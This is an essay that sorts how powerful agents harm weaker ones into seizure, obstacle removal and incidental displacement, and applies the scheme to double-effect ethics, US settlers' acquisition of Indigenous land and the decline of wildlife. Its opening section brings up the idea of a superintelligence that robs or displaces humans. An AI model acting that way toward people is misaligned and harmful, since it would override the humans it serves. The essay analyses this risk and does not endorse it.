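# Deliberate expropriation and incidental displacement: how powerful agents treat weaker ones

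## Seizure and displacement: two kinds of harm

A powerful agent can harm a weaker one by taking something from it, or by destroying what it depends on while doing something else. A hunter who shoots a fox to take its pelt needs the fox. A builder who buries a fox's burrow under a new car park may also kill the fox, but wants nothing from it and would have built the same car park on an empty field.

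Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long studied the difference between seizure and displacement, usually in cases where people have power over animals or poorer people. It now also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might be so strong that people could neither resist it nor offer it much. Some writers expect it to trade with people anyway, others expect it to rob them, and others expect it to displace them without malice, as a builder might displace a fox.

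### Three kinds of harm and a test

Deliberate expropriation is harm an agent does to get something the weaker party holds or produces. Incidental displacement is harm caused as a by-product of a project that would go ahead in the same way if the weaker party did not exist. Removing an obstacle falls between the two. The agent wants nothing the weaker party produces but harms it because it is in the way or is a threat, as when a farmer poisons foxes to protect lambs.

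These harms can be told apart by asking whether the agent would have acted the same way if the weaker party, or whatever it holds, had been absent from the start. If so, the harm is incidental displacement. If not, the next question is whether the agent would have regretted the absence or welcomed it. An agent that would have regretted it wanted something to take, while one that would have welcomed it wanted an obstacle gone. The test covers what the party holds because a burglar would be glad to find the owner gone, so considering only the owner would misclassify burglary as the removal of an obstacle. Burglary counts as seizure because the burglar would not have broken in without silver to steal, and would have regretted its absence.

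Tank and Thiele (2019) use a similar device in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Killing Animals for Food* to sort the ways food production kills animals. They observe that it tends to be bad news for the agent when an opportunity vanishes and good news when a difficulty does. This test can be applied to four of their cases.

A butcher kills a pig for meat. The butcher would be worse off without the pig, so this is expropriation. In German national parks, hunters shoot deer because too few large predators remain and too many deer would damage most of the young trees. The hunters would be glad if there were no deer to shoot, so the deer are an obstacle. People eat the venison afterwards, but the deer are still an obstacle as long as getting meat was no part of the hunters' aim.

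An old dairy cow is a less clear case, because the type of harm can depend on the price of low-grade beef. If the farmer kills her only to save on feed and shelter, she is an obstacle. If her carcass sells for more than the slaughter costs, the farmer would be sorry to find her gone, and the killing counts as expropriation.

A combine harvester kills mice in a field of grain. The driver knows that some are there but would drive the same rows at the same speed if there were none. This is incidental displacement. On Tank and Thiele's account, it remains so even if the driver spots a particular mouse and keeps going to save time, because knowing about the harm does not turn it into expropriation.

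Mixed motives are harder to judge. A hunter may want both a healthy forest and venison. Tank and Thiele sketch two ways to judge her. One is by her worst aim. The other is to find the least objectionable set of aims that would have been enough to make her shoot, and judge her by the worst aim in that set. The second fits the absence test better because it leaves out aims that made no difference to what she did.

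### Double effect and Quinn's version of it

The philosophical debate behind this classification is much older. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Alison McIntyre traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that the killing is not the aim and the force is no more than necessary. The doctrine of double effect, which later Catholic writers developed from that argument, concerns acts with one good result and one bad one. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may perform such an act if four conditions hold together:

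- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and hold that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

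Double effect does not excuse every unintended harm. McIntyre says that plausible versions also require agents to keep the side effects small, and she endorses Michael Walzer's argument that they must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to do so. A builder who regrets destroying the fox's burrow and has looked for another site may be able to appeal to double effect, but a builder who never considered the fox has a much weaker case.

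The philosopher Warren Quinn published the version that Tank and Thiele apply in 1989. Quinn called harmful agency direct when the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further a purpose through that involvement, and harm results. He called other harmful agency indirect. He then divided direct agency into opportunistic agency, which "benefits from the presence of the victim", and eliminative agency, which "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". Other things equal, he thought opportunistic harm the hardest to justify, eliminative harm somewhat easier and indirect harm easier still. These correspond roughly to the three kinds of harm above: expropriation, removal of an obstacle and incidental displacement. The burglary of an empty house fits awkwardly in his scheme, because Quinn was writing about what agents do to victims and the burglary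 never involves the owner in anything.

McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, uses an example to compare elimination with side effect. A man fleeing from a murderer has to cross a narrow, wobbly bridge on which an innocent hiker is standing. If he shakes the bridge to make her fall, he kills her to remove an obstacle. If he runs across, expecting his steps to shake her off and ready to leap over her if she hangs on, he kills her as a side effect. He would run the same way if the bridge were empty. McMahan thinks both acts are normally wrong when only one life is at stake, so for him the difference in kind does not settle what the man may do.

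Quinn wanted to avoid the old problem of closeness. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, recall Philippa Foot's story of explorers in a flooding cave whose only exit is blocked by a fat man stuck in its mouth. If they used dynamite to clear the exit, they might plead afterwards that they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. The builder could similarly plead that the plan was only to level the ground. The absence test deals with both cases without our having to determine exactly what the agent meant. The explorers would not light the fuse if nobody were in the hole, but the builder would level the ground even if there were no burrow in it.

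Fischer and colleagues also object to Quinn's ranking. They imagine a bomb in a library, in a box beside some valuable books. In one version, people who want to save the books ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box, and she dies carrying it away. In another, they carry the box across the room themselves, put it on the table where Mary is working, and run. On Quinn's account, sending Mary is direct agency and leaving the bomb beside her is indirect agency, so the second should be easier to justify. The two seem equally bad to Fischer and colleagues. This is a strong objection to the ranking and a good reason not to treat incidental harm as mild. It is a much weaker objection to sorting harms into these two kinds, since the people would have put the bomb on that table whether or not Mary was sitting there.

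Another reason for caution about the labels is that people are readier to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, a finding by Joshua Knobe that McIntyre reports. Many people would say that someone who diverted a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower meant to kill him, but they would not say this of someone who diverted it to save five lives. Similarly, a reader who dislikes car parks may be inclined to see the builder as a thief. Asking what the builder would have done on an empty plot offers some protection against this bias.

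Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, go further and deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible in the way that defenders of double effect suppose. They may be right, but the three-way classification would still be useful because it also concerns what would make an agent stop. A hunter stops when there is nothing left worth taking, while the builder stops when the car park is no longer profitable, however many foxes are left.

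### When clearing land is also taking

We have assumed so far that the ground under the burrow was never the fox's. But the builder wants that ground and could not build the car park without it. So the result of the test depends on whether the ground counts as something the fox holds. If it does, the builder is expropriating the fox after all.

Quinn's theory cannot settle this, because it needs a separate account of what rights the victim has. Fischer and colleagues point out that he applied it to cases in which the agent violates somebody's rights, and that it gives odd results without that restriction. For example, a commander who orders soldiers into battle in a justified war would count as a direct harmful agent whenever some of them died.

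In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not, and the creatures could own nothing that people had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans were so much stronger than the "Indians" that they had been tempted to imagine the same relation held between them, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

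Hume's reasoning makes property depend on the power to resist, which many people will find hard to accept. In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), the philosopher John Hadley instead bases wild animals' claims to their habitat on their basic needs, however weak the animals are. But Hume's remark about Europeans shows how much depends on whether the stronger party recognizes the weaker one's claim. A settler who thinks a valley is empty may fell the same trees as a settler who knows that a village owns it. The villagers lose the valley either way, but the first settler would describe the loss as a side effect and the second would have to call it a seizure.

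So whether a harm counts as expropriation or displacement depends partly on whether the strong agent recognises the weaker party's holdings. Recognition also has practical effects, because a party whose claim to the land is recognised can sell that claim.

### What might hold a strong agent back

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who has no part in the decision. The lost burrow is an externality of the car park. The builder counts the cost of land, labour and tarmac, but not the loss of the burrow.

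Opportunity cost is what a resource would yield in its best alternative use. Suppose the car park would earn £100,000 on the fox's plot and £95,000 on an empty plot next door. Sparing the burrow would then cost the builder £5,000. If there were no other plot, sparing the burrow would cost the full £100,000.

An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement. The builder's outside option is to build, and the fox's is to lose its burrow, so any bargain has to leave the builder at least as well off as building would. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other side of a bargain, negotiating with it and holding it to account. These costs are prohibitive with a fox, and even with ten thousand households in the path of a reservoir they may exceed anything a bargain would save.

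Resistance works better against expropriation than against displacement. A hunter who risks a mauling for every pelt will hunt less, or hunt something else. To deter the builder, the fox would have to threaten the project itself, and the builder would have to notice the threat before the machines arrived. Successful resistance can also put the weaker party in more danger, because delaying the work gives the builder a new reason to want it gone.

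Trade can replace seizure when the weaker party makes something the stronger one wants, and the stronger one would lose more by seizing it than by buying it, counting the fighting, the guarding and the spoiled goods. A merchant who buys furs from the same trappers every winter has a reason to keep them alive and working. The builder wants nothing the fox makes, so trade is possible there only if the fox, or someone acting for it, owns the ground and the builder accepts that ownership.

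Payment can work where trade does not. Someone who cares about the fox could offer the builder £6,000 to use the plot next door, and the builder, who loses only £5,000 by moving, should accept. This requires someone with the money to pay, a builder who loses little by moving, and a deal that costs little to arrange. Paying a robber the same money would be paying a ransom, and he may come back for more. Payment can create a bad incentive even with builders. If people are known to pay builders to leave foxes alone, a landowner may draw up plans for unneeded car parks in order to be paid not to build them.

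A law against theft or deliberate killing can stop the hunter but does not cover a builder who neither steals nor aims to kill. To cover the builder, lawmakers have to regulate ordinary useful work, as US wildlife law does through its rules on incidental take. The law of war also imposes duties to limit incidental harm. Under the customary rules that McIntyre quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and give effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit a warning.

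Legal protection can also turn an animal into an obstacle. Tank and Thiele note that a dairy farmer could avoid the expense of an old cow by letting her starve, if animal protection laws did not generally forbid it. Because of those laws, keeping her alive costs the farmer money, and killing her ends the expense. A ban on burying occupied burrows would likewise give the builder a reason to hope that the burrow is empty, or to empty it. Any law also needs an enforcer whom the strong agent cannot ignore.

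That leaves concern for the weaker party, the only restraint that Hume thought would protect his imagined creatures. Some forms of concern prevent only deliberate harm. A person who would be ashamed to rob or kill may still drive over a burrow without a thought, whereas someone who cares whether the fox lives has a reason not to shoot it and a reason to build the car park elsewhere. An indifferent agent, one that gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to the weaker party, has neither reason. It will spare the fox only when that suits its other aims, such as when the pelt is worth less than the cartridge or the plot next door is cheaper.

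## Indigenous land: purchase, force and neglect, 1600 to 1890

Between the early seventeenth century and the early twentieth, settlers and their governments acquired nearly all the land in what is now the United States from the Indigenous nations living there. Europeans also wanted furs, allies and sometimes labour from those nations, but in the long run they wanted the land more. Unlike a fox displaced by a car park, the nations could fight, trade and negotiate, and by the middle of the eighteenth century even settlers accepted that the nations owned any land they had not sold. The nations lost it anyway, which is one reason their history comes up in arguments about whether advanced AI would deal fairly with humans.

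### The fur trade and its end

In the fur trade, Europeans depended on Native people. European hatters wanted beaver, and Native hunters trapped the animals, prepared the skins and brought them to the trading posts, so traders had good reason to keep the peace. While France and Britain were rivals in the interior, a Native nation could also take its furs and warriors to the other side.

France gave up its claims there in 1763, but Native nations kept some leverage because the early United States was weak. It had little money and no real army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. By 1790 its government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruders on Native land, and that the government would rather send troops against them.

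Farmers had much less reason than fur traders to want Native neighbours, because a nation that moved west left land for farmers but deprived traders of their suppliers. The number of farmers also kept growing, as the settler population rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Meanwhile, Native nations were becoming economically dependent on white society. The historian Richard White, interviewed in American Heritage about his work, showed how this happened gradually to the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos.

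Native people might also have gained leverage from their labour. Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, writes that colonists generally tried at first to get Native people to work for them but soon gave up in most industries. Captives could escape into country they knew, where others would help them, and many died of European diseases. So the colonists brought in enslaved Africans, whom they kept alive as valuable property, while Indians merely "got in the way of settler expansion". On this account, slavery was expropriation, while colonists drove Native people off as an obstacle. Being useful gave enslaved people far less leverage than the fur hunters had, because enslaved people could not take their work to a rival buyer.

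### When to buy and when to fight

In *Raid or Trade*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why settlers bought land from Native nations in some periods and fought for it in others. They adapted economists' work on why people go to court when settling is cheaper. According to Truth on the Market's summary, each side first decides whether to press its claim or abandon it, and in the early years Native nations often gave way when settlers moved in. If both sides press their claims, they must make a deal or fight. Fighting wastes lives and property, so some price would usually leave both sides better off than a war.

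For example, suppose a tract is worth $1,000 to either side, a war would cost each side $100, and both expect the settlers to win six times in ten. War is then worth $500 to the settlers (six-tenths of $1,000, less the $100), so they should prefer to buy at any price below $500. War is worth $300 to the nation (four-tenths of $1,000, less the $100), so it should accept any price above $300. They can therefore agree on any price between $300 and $500.

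If the settlers get better rifles and both sides now expect them to win nine times in ten, war is worth $800 to the settlers and nothing to the nation, so the price of the land falls to between zero and $200. The nation still gives up the land by treaty, without fighting, but gets very little for it.

War is more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the settlers think they would win eight times in ten and the nation thinks the settlers would win only five, the settlers will offer at most $300 and the nation will demand at least $400.

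A standing army makes this worse because it lets settlers fight at other people's expense. Suppose the settlers put their chance of winning at 70 per cent and the nation puts the settlers' chance at 55 per cent. If the settlers must pay for their own war, they will offer up to $400 and the nation will accept $350, so a deal is possible. If the federal army fights for them for free, they will offer no more than $300, which the nation will refuse. Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers can gain personally from a war even when the population as a whole loses by it.

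Negotiating has costs, such as finding out who has the authority to sell and where the borders run. The American Conservative explains, in an account of the model, that these costs fall when a tribe's land rights are clear and other tribes recognise them. Superior weapons make negotiation less likely because they make war cheaper. Avoiding war then saves less, and at some point the saving no longer covers the cost of negotiating.

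### What the treaties and battles show

Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles fit this account fairly well. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes journalist John Tierney's summary of them. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Tierney links the change to the standing army that the United States established during its war with Mexico in the 1840s and expanded in the Civil War. Before that, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia.

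The end of the treaties is weaker evidence of a decline in bargaining than it seems. Congress abolished treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives had to fund treaties but had no vote on them. The government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order, so the number of new treaties would have dropped to zero even if it had bargained as much as before.

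The role of the army is also in dispute. Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, studied fighting between the army and Native nations in the West month by month from 1869 to 1890. They found that the army's size had no significant effect, but that immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of a conflict by about 46 per cent. To test whether immigration caused conflict, they used the dates of British recessions, which pushed people to emigrate for reasons unconnected with the American West. But their data begin after the army had become a permanent force, so they show that a somewhat larger army made little difference, not that settlers would have fought as readily with no army. Railways may have increased conflict partly through the mechanism in Anderson and McChesney's model, since new settlements along the line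 gave troops nearby bases and made campaigns cheaper.

### From purchase to coerced sale

A bigger problem with the counts is that they treat every treaty as a trade. In *How the Indians lost their land* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner argues that earlier scholars had overemphasized outright seizure, and that settlers acquired most of the land through the legal forms of purchase and treaty. But in his account, these transactions ranged from free exchange to something close to theft, depending on the time, the place and the balance of power. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (2006), the historian Eric Foner stressed that whites had coveted Indian land from the start and eventually got almost all of it.

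Early colonists often bought land directly from Native owners. In 1763 the British Crown reserved for itself the right to buy Native land, and in 1790 Congress did the same for the federal government. This protected Native nations from some private swindlers, but it also left them with only one lawful buyer. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) and held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but not to sell it to whomever they pleased. Banner, who describes this shift in a chapter title as "from ownership to occupancy", gives two main reasons for it: lawmakers now lived far from the frontier and its people, and squatters, who settled on land before anyone had surveyed it, were pressing Congress to let them stay.

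Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), explains the 1823 rule by the low prices it produced, since a sole buyer never has to outbid anyone. He agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the United States took few acres by direct force, but rejects their sharp division between raiding and trading. In his view, the government used whatever mix of purchase, threats and trickery cost it least, and Europeans would have been more brutal or more humane if that had been cheaper.

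Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this idea in four moves. The settlers choose how much violence to use, which can include threats and disrupting food supplies. The nation chooses how hard to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and the nation accepts it or goes to war. The early violence helps the settlers because it worsens what the nation can expect from war, so the nation will accept a lower price. The settlers use more violence when the nation is more closely tied to its land, and less when outside supporters make resistance easier. A nation that depends heavily on settlers' goods is less likely to face outright seizure, because the settlers can buy its acceptance for less. In this model, a peaceful sale may be a sign of how much damage came before it.

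Some evidence suggests that treaties did work like this. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force*, a study of treaty terms, that the government used its military superiority to pay less. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that it grew harsher over the nineteenth century.

The Cherokee case shows that by the 1830s a legal right could do little to protect Indigenous land. Georgia wanted the Cherokee nation's farmland and the gold that prospectors had found on part of it. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson supported removal. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land. The nation's government called the treaty invalid, but the army later enforced it by marching people to what is now Oklahoma. A simple count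 of treaties and battles would record one treaty and no battle, and so would miss the use of force.

Even a freely made agreement protected Indigenous land only if the government could make its own citizens obey it. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost the land without payment. Senator John Weller of California explained that the land the nations were to keep contained minerals, and that once mining there became profitable, the whole US Army could not have kept the miners out.

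### Disease, game and livestock

Settlers also did a great deal of harm without needing to intend it. They brought diseases to which Native people had never been exposed. They shot deer and cleared the woods where the deer lived. Their livestock ate wild food plants. In southern Idaho in the 1870s, settlers' hogs and cattle were eating the camas bulbs that the Bannock people gathered. The loss of the camas was incidental displacement, because the owners would have grazed the same animals on the same prairie even if nobody had ever gathered bulbs there.

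On the northern plains, Del Angel and colleagues describe how new railways disrupted the seasonal migration of the buffalo, which gave the Sioux their food and much else. This harm was incidental, since the companies would have laid the same track across an empty plain. Hunters did separate and far greater damage by slaughtering the herds. But the same railway project also involved deliberate harm. The 1862 act that authorised a line to the Pacific required the government to extinguish Indian titles along the route "as rapidly as may be". General William Sherman treated Indians as obstacles, writing in 1867 that he would not let "a few thieving, ragged Indians" stop the railways.

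Governments can also make deliberate use of the side effects of settlement. Kades calls disease and the loss of game the settlers' "natural allies", because both weakened nations and so reduced what the government had to pay for land. Disease had decimated the sellers of the land at issue in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. He argues that the law then steered settlement to take advantage of both effects, first by requiring compact settlement and later by giving land away under the Homestead Acts. If officials chose such rules to starve neighbouring nations out, the loss of game was a means to that end and no longer a side effect, even though the farmers who shot the deer only wanted food.

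It is hard to say how often officials planned the destruction of Indigenous peoples' game. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, drawing on Kades, name the Mohegan, Cherokee, Choctaws and Piankashaws, but they group peoples whose game the colonisers set out to destroy with peoples who complained of losing it. Those complaints are not evidence that officials planned the loss.

### Wolfe's objection

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers come to stay and to replace the old society with a new one, so they have to eliminate Native societies as such. He distinguished this "logic of elimination" from genocide, though he thought it had sometimes led to genocide. It could also work through removal or assimilation. He called invasion "a structure not an event". On this view, the destruction of Native societies was a necessary part of settlement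 rather than a by-product of farming.

Wolfe is right about the land itself. Settlers wanted land that Native nations held and that the United States had recognised as theirs, so taking it was expropriation. The land would also have been different if those nations had never existed. Wolfe points out that settlers took over land and crops that Native people had already improved, including corn, tobacco and grasslands they had made with fire. In 1669 a French traveller reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village.

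Wolfe's argument does not imply that every harm was intended. Smallpox would have spread from a trading post even if its owner wanted his customers to survive. The argument also explains why demand for land kept returning, including in the later evictions for national parks, better than it explains why the government bought land in one decade and fought for it in another. Wolfe accepted that the means varied with circumstances, so Anderson and McChesney's model can help explain that variation.

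J. Kēhaulani Kauanui warns in *A Structure, Not an Event* that scholars who cite Wolfe but write only about settlers can erase the people who resisted and survived. Some nations held on to land, at least for a time. In the 1860s the Sioux, Cheyenne and others fought the army over the Bozeman Trail, a settlers' route through their territory in Wyoming and Montana, and the treaty of 1868 left them in control of it. The army gave way partly because new railways had made the trail unnecessary. By 1838 officials in Michigan were urging Native communities to go west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Those who stayed had refused outright, but so had most of the Cherokee, who were forced out anyway. The most likely reason for the difference is that fewer settlers wanted land in Michigan than in Georgia.

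## How people displaced wild animals, 1800 to now

Since 1800, people have killed wild animals for meat, hides, oil and ivory, and cleared much of the land the animals lived on. The killing was mostly expropriation and the clearing mostly incidental displacement. Clearing threatens far more species than hunting does, but most of the loss of wild mammals by weight since 1850 was at sea, where whalers did most of the damage.

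### The bison, the Xerces blue and the passenger pigeon

The American bison is the best-known case of expropriation. The economist M. Scott Taylor estimated that 10 to 15 million bison were alive in the early 1870s and about 100 by the late 1880s. He traced the slaughter to a European tanning invention and strong European demand for hides, according to Conversable Economist's *How Globalization Nearly Exterminated the Buffalo*. Macmillan's *Buffalo Hide Imports*, a chart of his estimates, dates the invention to London in 1871. The invention let tanners turn bison hides into leather for industrial use. Britain and France imported more than 1 million hides in 1875 and about 3.5 million between 1871 and 1878.

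Some writers have seen the loss of the bison as closer to displacement than to expropriation. Heppler (2025), in *How Markets Replaced What Took Millennia to Build*, quotes the naturalist John Muir, who thought that the buffaloes "had to give place to better cattle". The economist Peter Hill similarly argues, in an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, that the bison died because the land under them had a more valuable use. He thinks the usual explanation, that hunters overused a resource nobody owned, ignores the rising value of grassland for cattle.

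The men who shot the plains bison in the 1870s earned their money from hides, not from empty pasture, and ranchers stocked much of the northern range only after the herds had gone. The price of hides explains the timing and speed of the slaughter, though Hill may be right that ranchers would have cleared the bison sooner or later. Once the bison were gone, few landowners wanted them back, given the price of cattle.

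Some army officers also wanted the bison killed because the herds fed the Plains peoples, whom the army was fighting. The historians Smits and William Dobak disagree over whether killing bison was government policy, according to an article in Connect Savannah. Smits quotes an officer named Dodge as saying, "Every buffalo dead is an Indian gone." He believes there was an unspoken policy, and notes that General Philip Sheridan tended to give embarrassing orders orally. Dobak objects that Smits relied on private journals and memoirs. Without a written order the policy remains unproven, but the army did kill bison and encourage others to do so.

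The slaughter of the bison did lasting harm to the peoples who depended on the herds, whether or not the hunters intended it. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains*, found that bison-reliant peoples had been among the tallest in the world, and that the generations born after the slaughter lost this entire height advantage. They also found that by the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher among bison-reliant nations than among nations that had never relied on bison.

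The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived only on the coastal dunes of San Francisco and disappeared because builders covered most of the sand with streets and houses. Nobody has seen one since the early 1940s. Collectors had pinned a few, but the builders wanted nothing from the butterfly and would have put up the same houses if it had never existed. Farming can also displace animals in this way. *The Biggest Threats to Biodiversity?*, an article from the American environmental group NRDC, gives the example of the Fresno kangaroo rat, a Californian rodent at risk from farmers ploughing up its habitat.

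The hide trade collapsed once bison were too scarce to be worth hunting, and a few animals survived, some in Yellowstone National Park. The builders had no such reason to stop as the butterfly became rarer.

The passenger pigeon suffered both deliberate expropriation and incidental displacement. In the early nineteenth century it was probably the most numerous bird in North America, with a population in the billions. It nested in enormous colonies and fed largely on acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts. Commercial hunters learned of new colonies by telegraph and sent the birds to city markets by rail. Some farmers also shot pigeons to remove a threat to their grain. Meanwhile, settlers cut down the forests that fed the birds. The last known passenger pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

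Hunting was probably the main cause, because much of the forest was still standing when the last big colonies vanished in the 1880s. Hunters took the young from the nests as well as the adults, so even a colony that escaped destruction might raise few chicks. Clearing the forest probably added to the decline by leaving fewer places with enough nuts to feed a colony.

Farming also gave people a reason to kill predators. From colonial times to the middle of the twentieth century, American governments paid bounties to exterminate wolves and mountain lions. Whiteley (2023), in *Property in Wolves*, argues that the bounties made raising livestock more profitable and so favoured it over wilder uses of the land. The governments were removing an obstacle, whereas the bounty hunters needed wolves to make a living.

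### Three rankings of causes

These cases do not show which kind of harm is more common. Three studies have tried to rank the causes of wildlife loss, with different results.

In 2016 Sean Maxwell and colleagues examined the threats to 8,688 species on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of species and their risk of extinction. Overexploitation affected 72 per cent of the species, agriculture 62 per cent and climate change 19 per cent, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016). The percentages add up to more than 100 because most of the species faced more than one threat.

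In *The greatest threats to species* (2022), Hogue and Breon used the same catalogue and got nearly the opposite result. They included all 20,784 species that the Red List classed as threatened with extinction and for which it recorded threats. Habitat destruction affected 88.3 per cent of these species and overexploitation 26.6 per cent.

They then tried to find the main threat to each species, because a Red List entry may include minor threats alongside serious ones. They drew a random sample of 2,155 species and read the reasons assessors had given for listing them. If two threats were clearly dominant, each got half a point. Habitat destruction was the main threat to 71.3 per cent of the species and overexploitation to 7.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Invasive species and diseases came next at 6.8 per cent, then pollution at 4.7 per cent and climate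 change at 1.8 per cent.

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues compared the causes of damage that had already happened. They screened 45,162 studies and kept 163 that compared the effects of at least two causes on some aspect of nature, such as the size of animal populations or the area of mangrove forest. They treated each comparison as a match between two causes and ranked the causes by how they did against one another. Counting studies would have been misleading, because scientists have studied some causes much more than others.

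Changes in land and sea use ranked first and direct exploitation second, but the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. Both ranked significantly above climate change and invasive species. Nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking.

### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement is about logging. Maxwell and colleagues counted it as overexploitation. As NRDC reports, their overexploited species therefore include the Bornean wren-babbler, a forest bird at risk from loggers who want only the trees. Hogue and Breon call a species overexploited only if people harvest it, and they count logging's damage to species other than the trees as habitat destruction.

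Their definition is closer to the absence test. The loggers would fell the same trees if the wren-babbler did not exist, so they displace the bird, although they seize the trees. The choice of definition changes the totals a lot, because logging threatens 46 per cent of land vertebrates, according to Red List figures in *LIFE*, a paper on measuring extinction risk. Jaureguiberry and colleagues also count logging as exploitation, so their near-tie between exploitation and land use probably understates the share of displacement.

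Even Hogue and Breon's categories do not match the two kinds of harm exactly. In the Gulf of California, fishers set nets for the totoaba, a fish with a valuable swim bladder, and incidentally drown the vaquita, a small porpoise. In their count of all threats, Hogue and Breon put most harm from fishing under overexploitation, including harm to animals that nobody meant to catch. Agriculture is also a mixed category in Maxwell and colleagues' study, covering both the kangaroo rat, whose habitat farmers plough up, and the African wild dog, which ranchers kill to protect their livestock.

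The studies also measure different things. The Red List gives a rare frog the same weight as a whale, and many threatened species have such small ranges that a few new farms could destroy them. A count of threatened species therefore tends to give more weight to land clearing than a count of animal deaths would. In the studies that Jaureguiberry and colleagues reviewed, land and sea use ranked first and exploitation second as causes of change in species' populations. For changes in which species live together in a place, climate change ranked first and exploitation fourth.

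On land, changes in land use ranked significantly ahead of exploitation. In the oceans, where people cannot plough and mostly seek living things, exploitation ranked first and climate change second.

The ranking changes again with the kind of animal and the period. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, note that overexploitation is more likely to threaten large vertebrates, while small ones are more vulnerable to habitat loss. They think that hunting caused most of the extinctions of very large animals in the last ice age, probably with climate change contributing, and that habitat loss became a major cause as farming intensified. On islands, rats, cats and other species that people brought have often done the most damage. This harm was also usually incidental, as when rats came ashore from ships.

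Bellard and colleagues conclude that global rankings of threats are of little use to conservationists, partly because the threats make one another worse. A new road through a forest, for example, destroys habitat and also lets poachers in. They are probably right that a world ranking is a poor guide to protecting a particular place. But the rankings do support the narrower conclusion that, on land today, more species are in danger because people want their habitat than because people want the animals themselves.

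### The loss by weight

A species can lose 99 per cent of its members and still count as one species, so species counts don't show how many animals have been lost. In 2025 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's wild and domestic mammals since 1850. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 60 million tonnes today, a fall of about 70 per cent. Over the same period, the combined weight of people and their domestic mammals rose from about 200 million tonnes to 1,100 million. Wild mammals' share of all mammal weight fell from around half in 1850 to about 5 per cent by 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

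The nineteenth-century figures are uncertain, and the publisher's summary of the study on Nature Asia puts the fall in wild mammals more cautiously at "more than half".

Marine mammals account for most of the fall in the total weight of wild mammals since 1850. Their weight fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, roughly 90 million of the 140 million tonnes lost overall. The main cause was industrial whaling in the middle of the twentieth century. Whalers went to sea for the whales' oil and meat, so expropriation accounts for most of the loss by weight. Whale numbers have only partly recovered since a ban on commercial hunting of great whales took effect in 1986.

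On land, the causes are harder to separate. Figures from the Weizmann Institute of Science imply that the total weight of wild land mammals fell from about 70 million tonnes in 1850 to 20 million today, although Daily Maverick (2025) gives only about 50 million for 1850. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now. That elephant population has mostly disappeared, so it may account for more than a third of the weight lost on land. Hunters killed huge numbers of elephants for ivory, but farmers also took over much of their range.

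Starting in 1850 leaves out earlier losses. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, before farming had spread. Hunting also continues today. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. An earlier estimate put the total weight of mammals in the region's forests at only about 2 million tonnes in 2000.

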